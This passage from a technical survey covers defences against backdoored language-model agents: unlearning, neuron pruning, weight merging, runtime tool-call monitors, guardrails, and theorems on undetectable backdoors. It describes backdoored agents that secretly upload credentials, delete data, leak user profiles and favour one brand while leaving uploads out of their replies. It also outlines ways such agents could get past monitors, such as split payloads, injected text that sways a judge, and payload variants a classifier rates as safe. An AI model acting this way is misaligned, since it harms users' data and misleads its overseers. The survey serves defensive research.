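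| Dilution with clean knowledge | Not needed | About 10% of the training data | A trusted base model, from which the defender trains a clean one | No |

### Unlearning one backdoor to suppress others

A defender who knows a trigger can train the model to ignore it by inserting the trigger into ordinary text, keeping the text's normal continuation, and training the model on the result. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) asked whether this also weakens backdoors the defender doesn't know about.

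The researchers studied six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. They aimed to have eight backdoors in each model, although a few did not work. Every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. Two backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, two changed its letters to upper or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time and tested all the backdoors again.

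On Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor left it nearly unchanged. The fixed-sentence backdoors persisted most, and their success rates stayed near 100% on average when the researchers removed any of the other kinds. A control run on clean text without triggers had no effect on the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting did not cause the suppression.

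To explain when unlearning spreads, Bouger and colleagues compared how different removals change the model. For prompts that contain one particular trigger, they measured how far each component's activations moved from their values before the removal. If *d<sub>ℓ</sub>*(*i*) is the average movement of component *ℓ* under removal *i*, the distance between two removals is

$$\mathrm{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_{\ell}\left|d_\ell(i) - d_\ell(j)\right|$$

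Suppose a model has three components. On prompts with the French trigger, removing the French backdoor changes the components by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, and removing the German one changes them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. The distance between the two removals is 0.1. If removing the "BOB" backdoor changes the components by 0.1, 0 and 0.1, its distance from the French removal is 0.7, and it will probably leave the French backdoor in place.

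In the real models, smaller distances were associated with lower attack success, with rank correlations of about 0.7 to 0.95. This may partly result from how the researchers measured distance. They used triggered prompts, and on those prompts a model that has stopped responding to the trigger should have activations similar to those of a model whose backdoor was removed directly. A defender also can't calculate the distance for an unknown backdoor, because that requires the trigger.

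Bouger and colleagues propose that defenders plant a backdoor of their own and then remove it, in the hope of suppressing an attacker's backdoor too. Their experiments on Gaperon come closest to testing this. Gaperon's developers had planted language-switching backdoors during pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues later added others. Removing one of the added backdoors, the lower-case one, also reduced the success of the language-switching backdoors.

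Removing the backdoors had little effect on ability. Qwen3-8B scored 70.0 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, before removal and 69.5 to 69.8 afterwards. But the training that planted the backdoors had already lowered the score from 74.7, and a defender who plants her own backdoors might see a similar drop.

The larger doubt is about the triggers. All but one were three unusual words, so the models may have learned to ignore that pattern. The exception was a row of ten owl emojis, which Bouger and colleagues used for the positive-tone backdoor. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They did not test a date, a topic or a tool result, which are more likely triggers for an agent.

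### Pruning the neurons that respond to a trigger

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* describes a method called DeCNIP, which weakens a small number of neurons. It is designed for backdoors that make a chat model obey harmful requests it would normally refuse. DeCNIP works in three steps:

1. It searches for short strings that make the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. These strings stand in for the unknown trigger.
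2. It compares each neuron's average activation on harmful requests that contain those strings with its average on normal inputs, which include harmful requests without them.
3. It selects the neurons that change most and multiplies their weights by a small factor.

A neuron with positive activations is selected if its increase is large both in absolute terms and relative to its normal level:

$$A_{\text{trig}} - A_{\text{normal}} > \eta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{A_{\text{trig}} - A_{\text{normal}}}{A_{\text{normal}}} > \lambda$$

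For Llama-2-7B, the thresholds are η = 1 for the absolute increase in a neuron's activation and λ = 0.25 for the relative increase. A neuron that rises from 2 to 3.5 meets both, since its increase is 1.5, or 75%, while one that rises from 10 to 11.5 meets only the absolute threshold because its increase is just 15%. In some parts of the network, DeCNIP also selects neurons whose activation changes sign, if the change is large enough.

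The table gives average attack success rates over four attacks. The last column uses the attackers' original triggers.

| Model | No defence | Safety fine-tuning | Ordinary pruning | DeCNIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4% | 54.1% | 20.9% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 52.7% | 37.0% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0% | 2.1% | 25.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 1.2% | 32.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 3.1% | 33.3% | 0.2% |

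DeCNIP changed about 0.1% of the neurons on average, and the models kept about 97% of their ability on tests of conversation, coding and everyday instructions. It also cut the average attack success rate on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 56.5% to 7.3%. Safety fine-tuning did nearly as well on Gemma and the two Qwen models but left more than half of the attacks working on the Llama models.

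The multiplying factor sets the strength of the pruning. The paper's list of settings gives it as 0.01, but its discussion recommends 0.1 and reports that very low values caused a collapse in ability.

The researchers describe DeCNIP as a method for defenders who don't know the trigger. But in their tests, the search accepted a string only if it worked at least 90% as well as the original trigger, so a real defender would have to set the threshold another way. The strings it found were mostly gibberish unrelated to the original triggers. Some might be general jailbreaks, which would also work on a model with no backdoor.

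Adapting the method to agents would require a different search. A *SilentCall* agent uploads credentials during a harmless request, so there is no refusal for a trigger to overcome. The defender would need to know or guess which tool calls to search for.

### Diluting the backdoor with clean knowledge

Lethe, the method that Chen and colleagues developed, mixes a suspect model with a clean one. It assumes that a customer sent a trusted model and her own data to an outside company for fine-tuning. The customer trains a second copy on about 10% of the clean data, then merges its weights with those of the returned model. In the simplest form of merging, each weight is

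$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = t\,\theta_{\text{clean}} + (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{suspect}}$$

Suppose the backdoor depends on a weight that training moved from 0 to 0.4 in the suspect model but that is still 0 in the clean copy. Merging the two with *t* = 0.5 gives a weight of 0.2. Both models have learned the legitimate task, so merging should weaken the backdoor more than it weakens performance on the task. Chen and colleagues' default method interpolates along an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line.

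Lethe also adds dictionary definitions of important words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. Merging lowers the attack's success rate much more than the definitions do. In a task that labels the emotion of short messages, merging alone cut the success rate of the multi-word trigger on Llama-2 from 100% to 12.9%. The definitions alone cut it only to 98.2%, and the two together cut it to 3.1%.

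| Model and task | Trigger or attack | Attack success, before and after | Score on clean inputs, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, film reviews | Several words together | 100% → 6.6% | 91.4% → 93.9% |
| Llama-2-7B, chat | Spread over several turns | 38.0% → 8.0% | 95.0% → 94.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, chat | Spread over several turns | 75.0% → 16.0% | 74.0% → 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, chat | Poisoned instruction data | 5.0% → 0% | 93.0% → 79.0% |

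The last row shows an unusually large loss of ability for a backdoor that rarely worked even before removal. In most tests the loss was under 3%. On two models without a backdoor, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, so a defender could use Lethe without first confirming that a model has a backdoor.

Chen and colleagues also tested Lethe against an attacker who had trained the model to resist merging. Lethe still reduced the attack's success rate to between 8.6% and 15.3%, depending on the model, but for Llama-2 the remaining rate was about five times as high as when Lethe was used against the ordinary attack.

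Someone who downloads an agent may have a trusted base model but not the publisher's clean training data. She could train the second model on her own examples, but merging it with the suspect model might then weaken useful skills that only the suspect model had learned, as well as the backdoor. If the backdoor was already in the base model, the second model would have it too.

### Why a lower attack success rate doesn't show that the backdoor is gone

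Suppose a defender finds one trigger, removes its effect and then sees no payload in 1,000 prompts that contain the trigger. By the rule of three, the payload rate for similar prompts is probably below 0.3%. This test doesn't limit how often a second trigger that she doesn't know about could produce the payload. In Bouger and colleagues' Llama model, a defender could remove the German backdoor, see the French one disappear as well, and conclude that unlearning had cleaned the model, even though the fixed-sentence triggers would still work nearly every time.

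The trigger she found may also only approximate the real one. Training against it could leave the real trigger working, as adversarial training did with the sleeper agents.

A small remaining success rate can also matter more for an agent than for a chatbot, because one harmful action, such as uploading credentials, may be all the attacker needs. After DeCNIP, the original triggers still worked 2.5% of the time on average. If an agent with a date trigger still uploaded credentials in 2.5% of conversations, it would have about a 92% chance of doing so at least once in 100 conversations.

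A convincing test would keep the trigger secret from the people who do the removal. One team would plant several backdoors with different kinds of trigger, and another would try to remove them without being told what they were. The first team would then test every original trigger and close variations of it. With *SilentCall* agents, it would run conversations dated 2026 and count uploads in the tool log. (A later section covers theoretical work on removing a backdoor without detecting it.)

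A developer who has the training data can avoid much of this uncertainty by deleting the poisoned examples and retraining from a trusted base model. With perfect screening, this would produce models like Pallakonda and colleagues' clean reference models, which never issued the upload and were almost as accurate on ordinary requests as the backdoored models.

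## Checking an agent's actions while it runs

A defender who can't be sure that a model is clean can still check what it does. To upload a password or delete a database, a backdoored agent has to issue a tool call, which the software that runs its tools receives before executing it. A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks calls before they are executed. Using one doesn't require knowing the trigger or having access to the training data or weights, so customers of a closed model can use one too.

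The monitor still has to recognise a harmful call, and few calls are harmful in every context. Copying a folder to cloud storage is routine if the user asked for a backup, but it is theft if she only asked how large the folder was.

### A fast classifier and a slower judge

A monitor can tell from a call alone whether it looks dangerous, but it needs the conversation to tell whether the user's request justifies it. Pallakonda and colleagues therefore built a monitor with two stages. The version they recommend works as follows:

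1. A small classifier reads the tool's name and arguments and rates the call safe, warning or critical.
2. Calls rated safe or warning run at once.
3. For a critical call, a language model called the judge reads the conversation so far and the proposed call. It decides whether the call directly serves the user's request or is a proportionate step towards it.
4. The monitor blocks the call if the judge finds it unwarranted or gives an answer that the software can't parse.

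When the developer asks which folders are filling up her disk, the classifier should rate the command that lists folder sizes as safe and the accompanying upload of her credentials as critical. The safe command runs after a few milliseconds. The judge finds nothing in her request that calls for an upload, so the monitor blocks it. She still gets her folder sizes because the monitor checks each call separately.

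The classifier has 66 million parameters, under 2% of the size of the smaller *SilentCall* agent. It was trained on 11,671 tool calls, none containing the *SilentCall* payload, that a much larger model had written and labelled. Pallakonda and colleagues tested the monitor on 10,007 shell commands from the conversations they had used to train the backdoored agents. Of these, 6,826 were legitimate and 3,181 were copies of the credential upload.

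| Judge | Calls it reviews | Payloads caught | False-positive rate | False alarms per 10,000 legitimate calls | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (classifier only) | – | 100% | 16.35% | 1,635 | 4 ms |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Warning and critical | 100% | 4.45% | 445 | 764 ms |
| Qwen3.5-2B, recommended | Critical | 100% | 1.73% | 173 | 520 ms |
| gpt-5-nano | Critical | 100% | 0.67% | 67 | 1,990 ms |
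| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Critical | 99.94% | 0.73% | 73 | 658 ms |

The two stages together raise fewer false alarms than either does alone, because a legitimate call is blocked only if both flag it. Alone, the classifier flagged 16.35% of legitimate calls and the judge, Qwen3.5-2B, flagged 7.4%. If their errors were independent, both would flag about 1.2% of legitimate calls. The actual figure is 1.73%, because the judge is more likely to err on calls that the classifier also gets wrong. It blocked about 11% of the legitimate calls that the classifier had flagged.

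Some of the classifier's false alarms were plain errors, such as flagging a command that lists the files a program has open. Others involved work that resembles an attack, such as installing a scheduled job or changing permissions on a shared disk, and only the conversation can show that the user wanted this work done.

An operator should expect shorter delays than those in the table, because payloads made up nearly a third of the test and all went to the judge. The classifier sent only 16.35% of legitimate calls to the judge. At Qwen3.5-2B's median time of 1.2 seconds, the average delay for legitimate calls would be about 200 milliseconds. About five in six would wait a few milliseconds, and the rest would wait over a second.

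False alarms are the larger drawback. If the false-alarm rate is 1.73% per call and errors are independent, a harmless task of 50 calls has about a 58% chance of at least one wrongly blocked call. Using gpt-5-nano, a small closed model from OpenAI, lowers that chance to about 29%, but the operator has to send conversations to an outside company.

### A single payload, copied 3,181 times

The perfect detection rate is weak evidence of how well the classifier would detect other payloads. The classifier doesn't read the conversation, so it received the same text 3,181 times and gave it the same score each time, which amounts to a single test.

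There is little room to tune the classifier's threshold. The classifier gave the payload a 0.9969 probability of being critical, and it gave one legitimate call 0.9975. Requiring a probability of at least 0.99 would have cut the false-positive rate to 5.0% without missing any payload, but requiring 0.999 would have missed every payload. Pallakonda and colleagues report the 0.99 threshold but didn't adopt it, because a threshold any closer to the payload's score would be fitted to a single example.

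The judge's test was more varied because each copy of the payload appeared in a different conversation. The smallest judge, Qwen3.5-0.8B, let two copies through. In both conversations, the user was asking about credentials for the same storage service that the payload uses, and the judge's output for one of them described the upload as "a reasonable, proportionate intermediate step". The classifier had correctly flagged both calls, so both leaks would have been blocked without this judge. The two larger judges blocked both calls.

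The payload also closely resembled what the monitor was designed to detect. The judge's instructions list external destinations and credentials as signs of an unwarranted call, and the classifier's labelling rules count credential theft as critical. The same rules label destructive file operations and the replacement of secrets as "warning", because developers often have good reasons for them. The recommended version of the monitor does not send calls labelled "warning" to the judge, so it might miss a backdoor that deletes files, like some of those described earlier.

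An operator who fears that kind of payload could also send warnings to the judge, but this would raise false alarms from 173 to 445 per 10,000 legitimate calls. Pallakonda and colleagues prefer to send only critical ratings because their classifier rated every payload they tested critical, but that reason doesn't apply to payloads it would rate lower.

The judge's temperature setting also affects its accuracy. All the results above come from judges running at temperature 0. In an earlier run at temperature 1, the default in the software that served the model, detection was lower at 73%, the false-positive rate was higher at 29%, and 12% of the answers were unreadable. The judge's explanations and confidence scores are also unreliable as evidence. Qwen3.5-2B correctly blocked one call but justified the block by naming a destination that the call didn't contain. It reported a confidence of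 0 for one correct block and 0.95 for two others.

The test used stored conversations and didn't include an agent trained to evade the monitor. Pallakonda and colleagues plan to release the classifier, and an attacker who has it could look for a version of the payload that the classifier rates as safe.

### Comparing the plan with the request

Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, propose a monitor called ReAgent that looks for contradictions instead of dangerous commands. It relies on agents that write a thought before each action. Call the user's instruction *I*, the thought at step *i* *T<sub>i</sub>* and the action *A<sub>i</sub>*. ReAgent makes two comparisons:

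- At each step, it checks whether the action *A<sub>i</sub>* is consistent with the thought *T<sub>i</sub>*.
- At the end of the task, it asks the agent's model *M* to work out from the thoughts alone what the instruction must have been, and checks whether this reconstruction is consistent with what the user really asked.

$$I' = M(T_1, \dots, T_n), \qquad \text{alarm if } I' \text{ contradicts } I$$

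Suppose a user asks an agent to find every occurrence of "error" in a log file, and a backdoor makes it delete all the text files as well. If the agent's thought mentions only the search, comparing the thought with the agent's actions reveals the deletion. If the thought also mentions the deletion, the reconstructed instruction becomes something like "find the errors and delete the text files", and comparing it with the user's request reveals the mismatch.

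Li and colleagues tested ReAgent on a file-management agent that deletes text files, a database agent that deletes rows, and a shopping agent that buys Adidas sneakers. They built each agent from GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and poisoned half of the training examples. The table gives the range across the three models. "Missed" is the share of attacks ReAgent failed to flag.

| Agent | Payload in thoughts and actions: missed | False-positive rate | Payload in actions only: missed | False-positive rate |
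|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 24–30% | 4–5% | 24–47% | 3–6% |
| Database | 4–10% | 6–8% | 2–33% | 5–10% |
| Shopping | 12–37% | 16–24% | 10–48% | 12–22% |

The other defences in the comparison did much worse. Rewording the user's request, pruning the model's weights and checking several of the model's answers against one another all left between 46% and 99% of attacks undetected or working. Rewording failed because removing a trigger word like "sneaker" changes what the user asked for.

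On a file agent built from the stronger GPT-4o, ReAgent missed 12% of attacks and had a false-positive rate of 6%. In one comparison, asking the model to explain each verdict lowered the false-positive rate from 38% to 6% and the share of missed attacks from 14% to 10%.

These detection figures overstate how much harm ReAgent would prevent. Li and colleagues count an attack as stopped whenever ReAgent flags it, but ReAgent reconstructs the instruction only after the agent has finished. That reconstruction accounted for most of the detections of backdoors that affect both thoughts and actions, so many of these detections would come after the agent had deleted the rows. ReAgent could check each action against its thought before the action runs, but to prevent harm, an operator would have to make the agent wait for the result.

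ReAgent also relies on the suspect model to judge itself. Li and colleagues argue that users would only adopt a model with good analytical skills, and that a backdoor leaves those skills intact, as it did in the agents they tested. But an attacker who controls the training could train the model to approve its own payload, which Li and colleagues didn't test. The *SilentCall* agents learned to omit their uploads from their replies just by training on examples that never mentioned the uploads, so similar training might well teach a model to overlook a contradiction. Using a separate model as the judge, as the two-stage monitor does, avoids this weakness.

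### The agent that always buys one brand

Li and colleagues identify the shopping agent as ReAgent's main difficulty. When a customer asks for sneakers, the agent buys sneakers, so its plan fits the request and its actions fit the plan. The only fault is that the agent ignores every other brand, which a record of a single purchase may not show.

ReAgent still caught between half and nine-tenths of these attacks, depending on the model. In the paper's example, it raised an alarm because the reconstructed instruction contained the word "Adidas" and the customer's request did not.

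That alarm detects a brand the customer didn't mention, which doesn't necessarily indicate a hidden preference, because an honest agent also has to pick a brand. The harmless requests in the test contained no trigger words, so the false-positive rates don't show how often ReAgent would flag a clean agent that compared the sneakers on offer and chose Adidas on merit. Even without such cases, the shopping agent had the highest false-positive rates of the three agents. Li and colleagues trace some false alarms to trivial differences, for instance when the customer wrote "below $40.00" and the reconstruction read "within my price range".

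A preference is much easier to see over many purchases than in one. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a clean shopping agent preferred Adidas in 9% of cases. If purchases are independent, it would choose Adidas five times in a row with probability 0.09<sup>5</sup>, or about six in a million, while an agent whose backdoor always works would do so every time. An operator could find this pattern in the purchase records without access to the model, but she would have to think to compare brands, and the agent would already have made the earlier purchases.

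### Guardrails that let the leak through

Many developers already use guardrail models, language models trained to flag unsafe text. Boisvert and colleagues tested two on their backdoored agents, which send private data to an outside server. LlamaFirewall checked for prompt injections, insecure code and hidden characters. Granite Guardian checked for jailbreaks, harmful content and unethical behaviour. Each guardrail inspected what the agent read and what it did next, and ended the task if it found a problem.

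| How the backdoor got in | Tasks | Attack success, no guardrail | With LlamaFirewall | With Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Customer service | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Poisoned training data | Websites | 100% | 93.9% | 95.2% |
| Poisoned environment | Customer service | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Poisoned environment | Websites | 91.7% | 84.6% | 92.7% |

LlamaFirewall did best on a 3-billion-parameter agent that had learned its backdoor in a retail setting and was then used to handle airline customers. It cut the attack success rate on that agent from 55% to 37%, but did not change the rate on the 7-billion-parameter version.

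The guardrails worked as designed. A customer-service agent routinely handles names, addresses and card details, and a call that sends such details to a web address contains no jailbreak, insecure code or abusive language. The call is wrong because the customer asked for something else. Boisvert and colleagues conclude that a defence has to consider the whole interaction and the user's goal.

The judge in the two-stage monitor does consider the request, which probably accounts for much of the difference. But nobody has run that monitor on these agents. Its classifier was trained on shell commands, file operations and emails, so it might rate an unfamiliar web tool as safe.

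Guardrails did no better at screening the training data before training. Boisvert and colleagues tried four on directly poisoned examples, and none found more than 8%. The one that found the most, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, also flagged 52% of the harmless customer-service conversations because they contained personal data.

AprielGuard was the exception, finding 69% of the poisoned website examples from the compromised environment and flagging none of the harmless ones. The poisoned examples contained a visible prompt injection, so there was malicious text to find. But filtering out the flagged examples would still have left about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned ones, and the web backdoor had begun to work with 225 in the researchers' tests.

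### A weight-based detector that flagged nearly everything

Boisvert and colleagues also tested a defence called Watch the Weights, which examines the model's internals during a task and not its calls. It starts from the difference between the fine-tuned model's weights and those of its base model, and breaks this down into a few dominant directions:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} \approx \sum_{k} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

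Each pair *u<sub>k</sub>*, *v<sub>k</sub>* describes one direction in which fine-tuning changed the model, and σ<sub>k</sub> gives the size of the change. If the fine-tuning planted a backdoor, activations should align with one of these directions far more strongly on a triggered task than on a clean one. The defender runs clean tasks and records how strongly the activations align with each direction. At run time, the detector flags any task whose alignment is outside the normal range.

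The detector caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless customer-service tasks and 100% of the harmless website tasks. On the website tasks, it therefore did no better than flagging everything.

Boisvert and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the clean tasks used to set the normal range. For customer service, they used 1,000 examples, of which only about 70 involved airlines, and then tested the detector on airline tasks, so ordinary airline conversations looked abnormal. An operator whose customers keep bringing new kinds of task would keep having this problem. The explanation fits the website results less well, because the 10,000 clean tasks there came from the same set of sites as the test and the detector still flagged everything.

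### Token probabilities

Some defences for chat models watch for words that a model is suspiciously keen to write. CleanGen, for example, compares the suspect model with a reference model. A simple score for a token is the ratio

$$r = \frac{p_{\text{suspect}}}{p_{\text{reference}}}$$

of the probabilities that the two models give it. If a backdoored model begins an upload command with probability 0.9 and a clean model would do so with probability 0.001, the ratio is 900. For an ordinary command that both models consider likely, it is close to 1.

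Feng and colleagues found only a weak signal of this kind in agents under attack. Averaged over their tasks and attacks, a detector based on it did only modestly better than guessing.

They blame the ordinary steps that surround an attack, but a simpler reason may be that their triggers were outside the model's weights. If the reference model reads the same poisoned text, it may also favour the harmful action, and the ratio then stays near 1 however well the attack works. The *SilentCall* agents, whose backdoor is in the weights, would be a fairer test of this method.

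### Moving a behavioural detector to another model

A detector can also look at the pattern of an agent's actions instead of their content. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) described each run by 51 numbers, such as the length of the longest step, the number of files read, the variety of tools and the size of the outputs. Standard classifiers learned from these numbers to separate normal runs from backdoored ones, and took less than a millisecond to classify each run.

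The data came from agents built on six models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, with about 100 normal and 100 backdoored runs for each. Sanna trained a detector on each model's runs and tested it on all six models, giving 36 combinations. Accuracy averaged 92.7% when a detector was tested on the same model it was trained on, and 49.2% when it was tested on a different one. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, since half of the runs were backdoored.

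Sanna attributes the drop mainly to timing, which varied a great deal between models, while the order of actions was more stable. Suppose normal runs on one model take 2 seconds per step and backdoored runs take 6. A detector trained on that model might set its threshold at 4 seconds. On a slower model, where normal runs take 7 seconds per step and backdoored runs take 11, it would flag every run and be right half the time.

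Giving the detector the model's identity raised accuracy to 90.6% across all six models. This is an easy fix for an operator who has labelled runs from every model she uses, including backdoored ones, but she won't have them for a model that came out last week. Even at 90.6% accuracy, the detector would flag about 940 of every 10,000 harmless tasks if its errors fell equally on harmless and backdoored runs.

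Sanna's study excludes backdoors in a model's weights, and none of the six models had one. In some runs, three to five malicious examples in the agent's instructions taught it to collect files when certain words appeared. In others, Sanna replaced the agent's tools with compromised versions. A trained backdoor that adds one quick call to an otherwise normal run, as in *SilentCall*, would barely change most of the 51 numbers.

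### Scanning a package or watching it run

Monitors that read only the agent's calls would miss the harm done by Sanna's compromised tools, because it happens inside the tool. The agent calls a tool to read a file, as the user wanted. The tool copies the contents to an outside server and then returns them as usual. A judge would approve the call because it is exactly what the user's request required.

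Agents increasingly use tools from strangers. These tools come in packages that combine scripts with written instructions for the model. A developer can scan a package before installing it, or watch what it does when it runs.

A scanner can read code before it runs, so it may find an upload command in plain text even if the script won't upload any files until 2027. Sanna argues that such scans still miss backdoors that activate only at run time. For example, a script can download its harmful part after installation. Written instructions are even harder to check because their effect depends on the model that reads them. A sentence that has no effect on one model may cause another to send out a customer list.

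Watching the package run shows what it does, but only if the observer can see activity below the level of the agent's tool calls. A record of every network connection would show the file-reading tool contacting an unknown server, while a record of tool calls would show only that the agent had read a file. In Sanna's data, the compromised tools were also detectable because they were slow, with a longest step of 12.3 seconds on average compared with 4.1 in normal runs, but a better-written tool could avoid this delay.

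A trial run in an isolated test environment can miss a backdoor, as any external test can, because the package may behave normally until its trigger appears. Monitoring during real use avoids this problem because the monitor is running whenever the trigger appears. The monitor must then block the connection, since logging it would be too late.

### What a monitor needs in order to work

A monitor has to receive enough of the call to know what it will do. This is harder than it sounds for agents that write code. An agent can save a script in one step and run it in the next, and the second call may contain nothing except a file name. A classifier that reads only the tool's name and arguments would have to judge the script from its title. A monitor can open the file first, but it then has to understand a program instead of a command. Attackers can also divide a payload among several calls, or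 among several agents, so that no single call looks harmful. (The next section covers payloads split among agents.)

The monitor also needs the user's request, kept separate from whatever the agent has read since. The two-stage monitor's judge reads the whole conversation, which can include a web page written by an attacker. If the attacker claims there that every customer record must go to a compliance server, the judge may accept this as a reason to send them. Boisvert and colleagues saw something similar when they screened training data. Two of their guardrails flagged even fewer poisoned examples when those contained a prompt injection, and the researchers think the injected text made the guardrails less effective. The effect was tiny, since both guardrails had found at most 1% to begin with, but it is a good reason to show the judge the user's own words first and mark everything else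 as untrusted.

Even a monitor that sees both the call and the request can only catch a payload that departs from the task. An upload has nothing to do with a question about disk space, but Zhang and Pei's agents leak the user's profile through what looks like a web search, which fits almost any question. Pallakonda and colleagues report that this attack got past two guardrail products, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard. To catch it, a monitor would have to detect that the search contains the user's medical history. Of these three attacks, the biased shopping agent departs least from its task.

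Finally, each call has to wait until the monitor allows or blocks it. If a person reviews the blocked calls and spends 30 seconds on each false alarm, the recommended two-stage monitor takes nearly an hour and a half of that person's time per 10,000 legitimate calls, and the version with gpt-5-nano takes about half an hour. An operator can reduce the load by holding only calls that send data out or change something permanently, and letting the agent read files without waiting. Reading a password does no harm until a later call sends it somewhere, and the monitor can still stop that call.

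## What has been proved about undetectable backdoors

Every detection method described so far misses some backdoors. A proof can sometimes show whether a better method would catch them, which an experiment can't do. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors escape every efficient way of inspecting a model, and a simpler theorem limits what any monitor can detect if it reads an agent's messages one at a time. Other theorems guarantee a defence. How much each result matters for a real agent depends on the assumptions behind the proof.

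### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company returns a backdoored model and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by making a tiny change to it, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount.

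Suppose the bank hires an auditor. The auditor can be any algorithm *A* that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The backdoor is undetectable if every such auditor satisfies

$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1]\right| \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$$

Here *h* is an honestly trained model, *h̃* is a backdoored one, and *A* is the auditor, which outputs 1 to raise an alarm. The two probabilities are the auditor's detection rate and false-positive rate. As λ, roughly the length of the secret key, grows, negl(λ) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of λ. With a long enough key, the auditor does almost no better than raising alarms at random.

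The definition has two versions. With query ("black-box") access, the auditor can only submit inputs and read the outputs. With weight ("white-box") access, she receives a complete description of the model.

### Any classifier, if the auditor can only ask questions

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can put a backdoor of the first kind in any classifier, assuming that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model gives the attacker's answer only if the input contains a valid signature. An auditor would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ, which the assumption rules out.

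Adaptive audits can't find backdoors of this type, because an input with an almost-valid signature gets the same response as an ordinary input. Even someone who has seen many triggered inputs can't construct a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that these backdoors can survive further training.

The theorem doesn't cover an auditor who has the weights, because she might find the part of the network that checks signatures.

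### Two simple models, even if the auditor has the weights

The results for weight access are much narrower. The main one covers random Fourier features, a method from 2007 that passes an input *x* through many cosines with random settings and trains only a weighted sum of the results:

$$\phi_j(x) = \cos\big(2\pi(g_j \cdot x + b_j)\big), \qquad h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_j w_j\,\phi_j(x)\Big)$$

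In the backdoored version, the random vectors *g<sub>j</sub>* have a hidden regularity. For a secret vector *k*, every product *g<sub>j</sub>* · *k* is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to an input therefore shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the cosines' signs and the model's decision. For example, if *g<sub>j</sub>* · *x* + *b<sub>j</sub>* is 0.1, the cosine is about 0.81. If *g<sub>j</sub>* · *k* is 3.5, adding *k* changes the sum to 3.6 and the cosine to about −0.81.

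An auditor without the key would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors to detect the regularity. Cryptographers have shown that this is at least as hard as problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) on which newer encryption standards rely. A second construction, for networks with one hidden layer of random weights, relies instead on the difficulty of finding a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

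In both cases, the attacker uses the honest training data and procedure and changes only the random numbers, so screening the data would find nothing. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the trainer could prove it ran the agreed procedure, but the proof would also have to cover where the random numbers came from.

### From simple classifiers to language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends undetectability under weight access to any neural network whose developer obfuscates it after training. Obfuscation rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing its behavior. The proof assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form in which no efficient algorithm can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two equally large programs that behave identically.

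The proof compares an honest model with one that contains a backdoor nobody can activate. The two behave identically, so their obfuscated versions look alike. Other cryptographic tools then hide the difference between this backdoor and one that the key holder can activate.

For language models, the researchers also assume a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount as they could a number. The researchers call their constructions purely theoretical.

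The theorem therefore covers language models, but only obfuscated ones. The open-weight models in the experiments described earlier are not obfuscated, and a defender could refuse to use any model that is. That would also rule out some models without backdoors, since a developer might obfuscate a model to protect trade secrets.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, remove both the obfuscation and the limit on the auditor's computing power. Their July 2026 theorem covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed set of random numbers that compresses *n* input values to *m*. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. For honest and backdoored models *M<sub>A</sub>* and *M<sub>B</sub>*, the theorem gives

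$$\mathrm{TV}(M_A, M_B) = \tilde{O}\big(\sqrt{m/n}\big)$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between detection rate and false-positive rate that any auditor can achieve, even with unlimited computing power. The gap isn't always tiny. For example, if the first layer compresses 10,000 values to 100, the square root is 0.1, ignoring the constants and logarithms that the notation omits.

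This backdoor also gives the attacker less control than the others. The attacker keeps a vector *z* such that inputs *x* and *x* + *z* produce almost the same output, while nobody else can efficiently find two inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. In a demonstration on pictures of clothing, the network produced unusually similar outputs for an ankle boot and an altered version of it. This could help an attacker get a forbidden input past a filter, but it doesn't let him choose the output, which he would need to do to make an agent upload a file. Standard language models also learn their first layer instead of fixing it at random.

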